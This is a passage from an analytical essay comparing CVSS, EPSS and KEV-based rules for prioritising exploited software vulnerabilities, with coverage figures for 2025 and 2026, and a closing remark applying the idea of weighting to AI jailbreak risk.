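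The CVSS stage then removed eight exploited flaws, and the researchers think it may have been wrong about two of them. Without that stage, coverage would have been 94.4%, but the list would have been longer. Conjunctive rules usually have this weakness, because they drop a flaw that fails one test even if it passes the others. Here, each removed flaw had already passed a check for real or likely attacks.

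KEV's success in this test doesn't mean that it can predict attacks, because the researchers used the catalogue as it stood at the end of the period. By then, CISA could already have learned of many of the same attacks as the security companies. KEV covered only 5.9% of the exploited flaws in the much broader sensor records that Jacobs and colleagues used.

*Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares a rule that combines CVSS, EPSS and KEV with one that treats every flaw scoring 9 or more on CVSS as urgent. The CVSS rule marked 336 unexploited flaws for immediate action. But the combined rule uses evidence of exploitation as an input, which partly explains why it can separate exploited flaws from the rest. In *A Multi-Dimensional Model and Algorithm for the Classification and Remediation*, Berger (2025) combines CVSS and EPSS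 with an SSVC-style tree, but had experts rate the design instead of testing it against attacks.

*Ties at the Top* avoids most of this hindsight by using only information available 30 days after a flaw's publication, then checking whether CISA added the flaw to KEV in the following 180 days. It doesn't test a combined rule, but its counts can be used to calculate how two simple ones would have done. The 2025 data cover flaws published from mid-March to December, and the 2026 data cover January to March.

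| Rule | Flaws selected, 2025 | Later in KEV, out of 40 | Flaws selected, 2026 | Later in KEV, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by CVSS | 1,919 | 5 | 758 | 4 |
| Top 5% by EPSS | 1,919 | 16 | 758 | 3 |
| On both lists | 268 | 2 | 135 | 2 |
| On either list | 3,570 | 19 | 1,381 | 5 |
| Top 10% by CVSS | 3,837 | 9 | 1,515 | 5 |
| Top 10% by EPSS | 3,837 | 20 | 1,515 | 3 |

Fixing every flaw on either 5% list beats using one list alone, but it takes nearly twice as much work, so the fair comparison is with the 10% lists. For slightly less work than those, the combination did about as well as EPSS in 2025 and as well as CVSS in early 2026. It was never clearly better than the best single method, but it is useful as insurance because a team couldn't have known beforehand which method would be best. The 11 cases are too few to show that CVSS was really better in 2026. Fixing only the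 flaws on both lists would have missed 38 of the 40 in 2025.

The same data show the limits of using likelihood only within a severity band. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on the 5% list. *Ties at the Top* filled those places by publication date, and the CVSS list caught five of the flaws that CISA later listed. Even perfect choices among the tied flaws would have caught only nine, compared with 16 for EPSS alone, because most of the flaws CISA listed had lower CVSS scores. With a wider band, such as all scores of 7 or more, likelihood would determine the order of more flaws.

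EPSS itself is the combination with the best record. It already draws on CVSS labels and KEV, and it learns its weights from past attacks. Without records of past attacks, AI developers would have to choose the weights themselves in any formula for jailbreaks.
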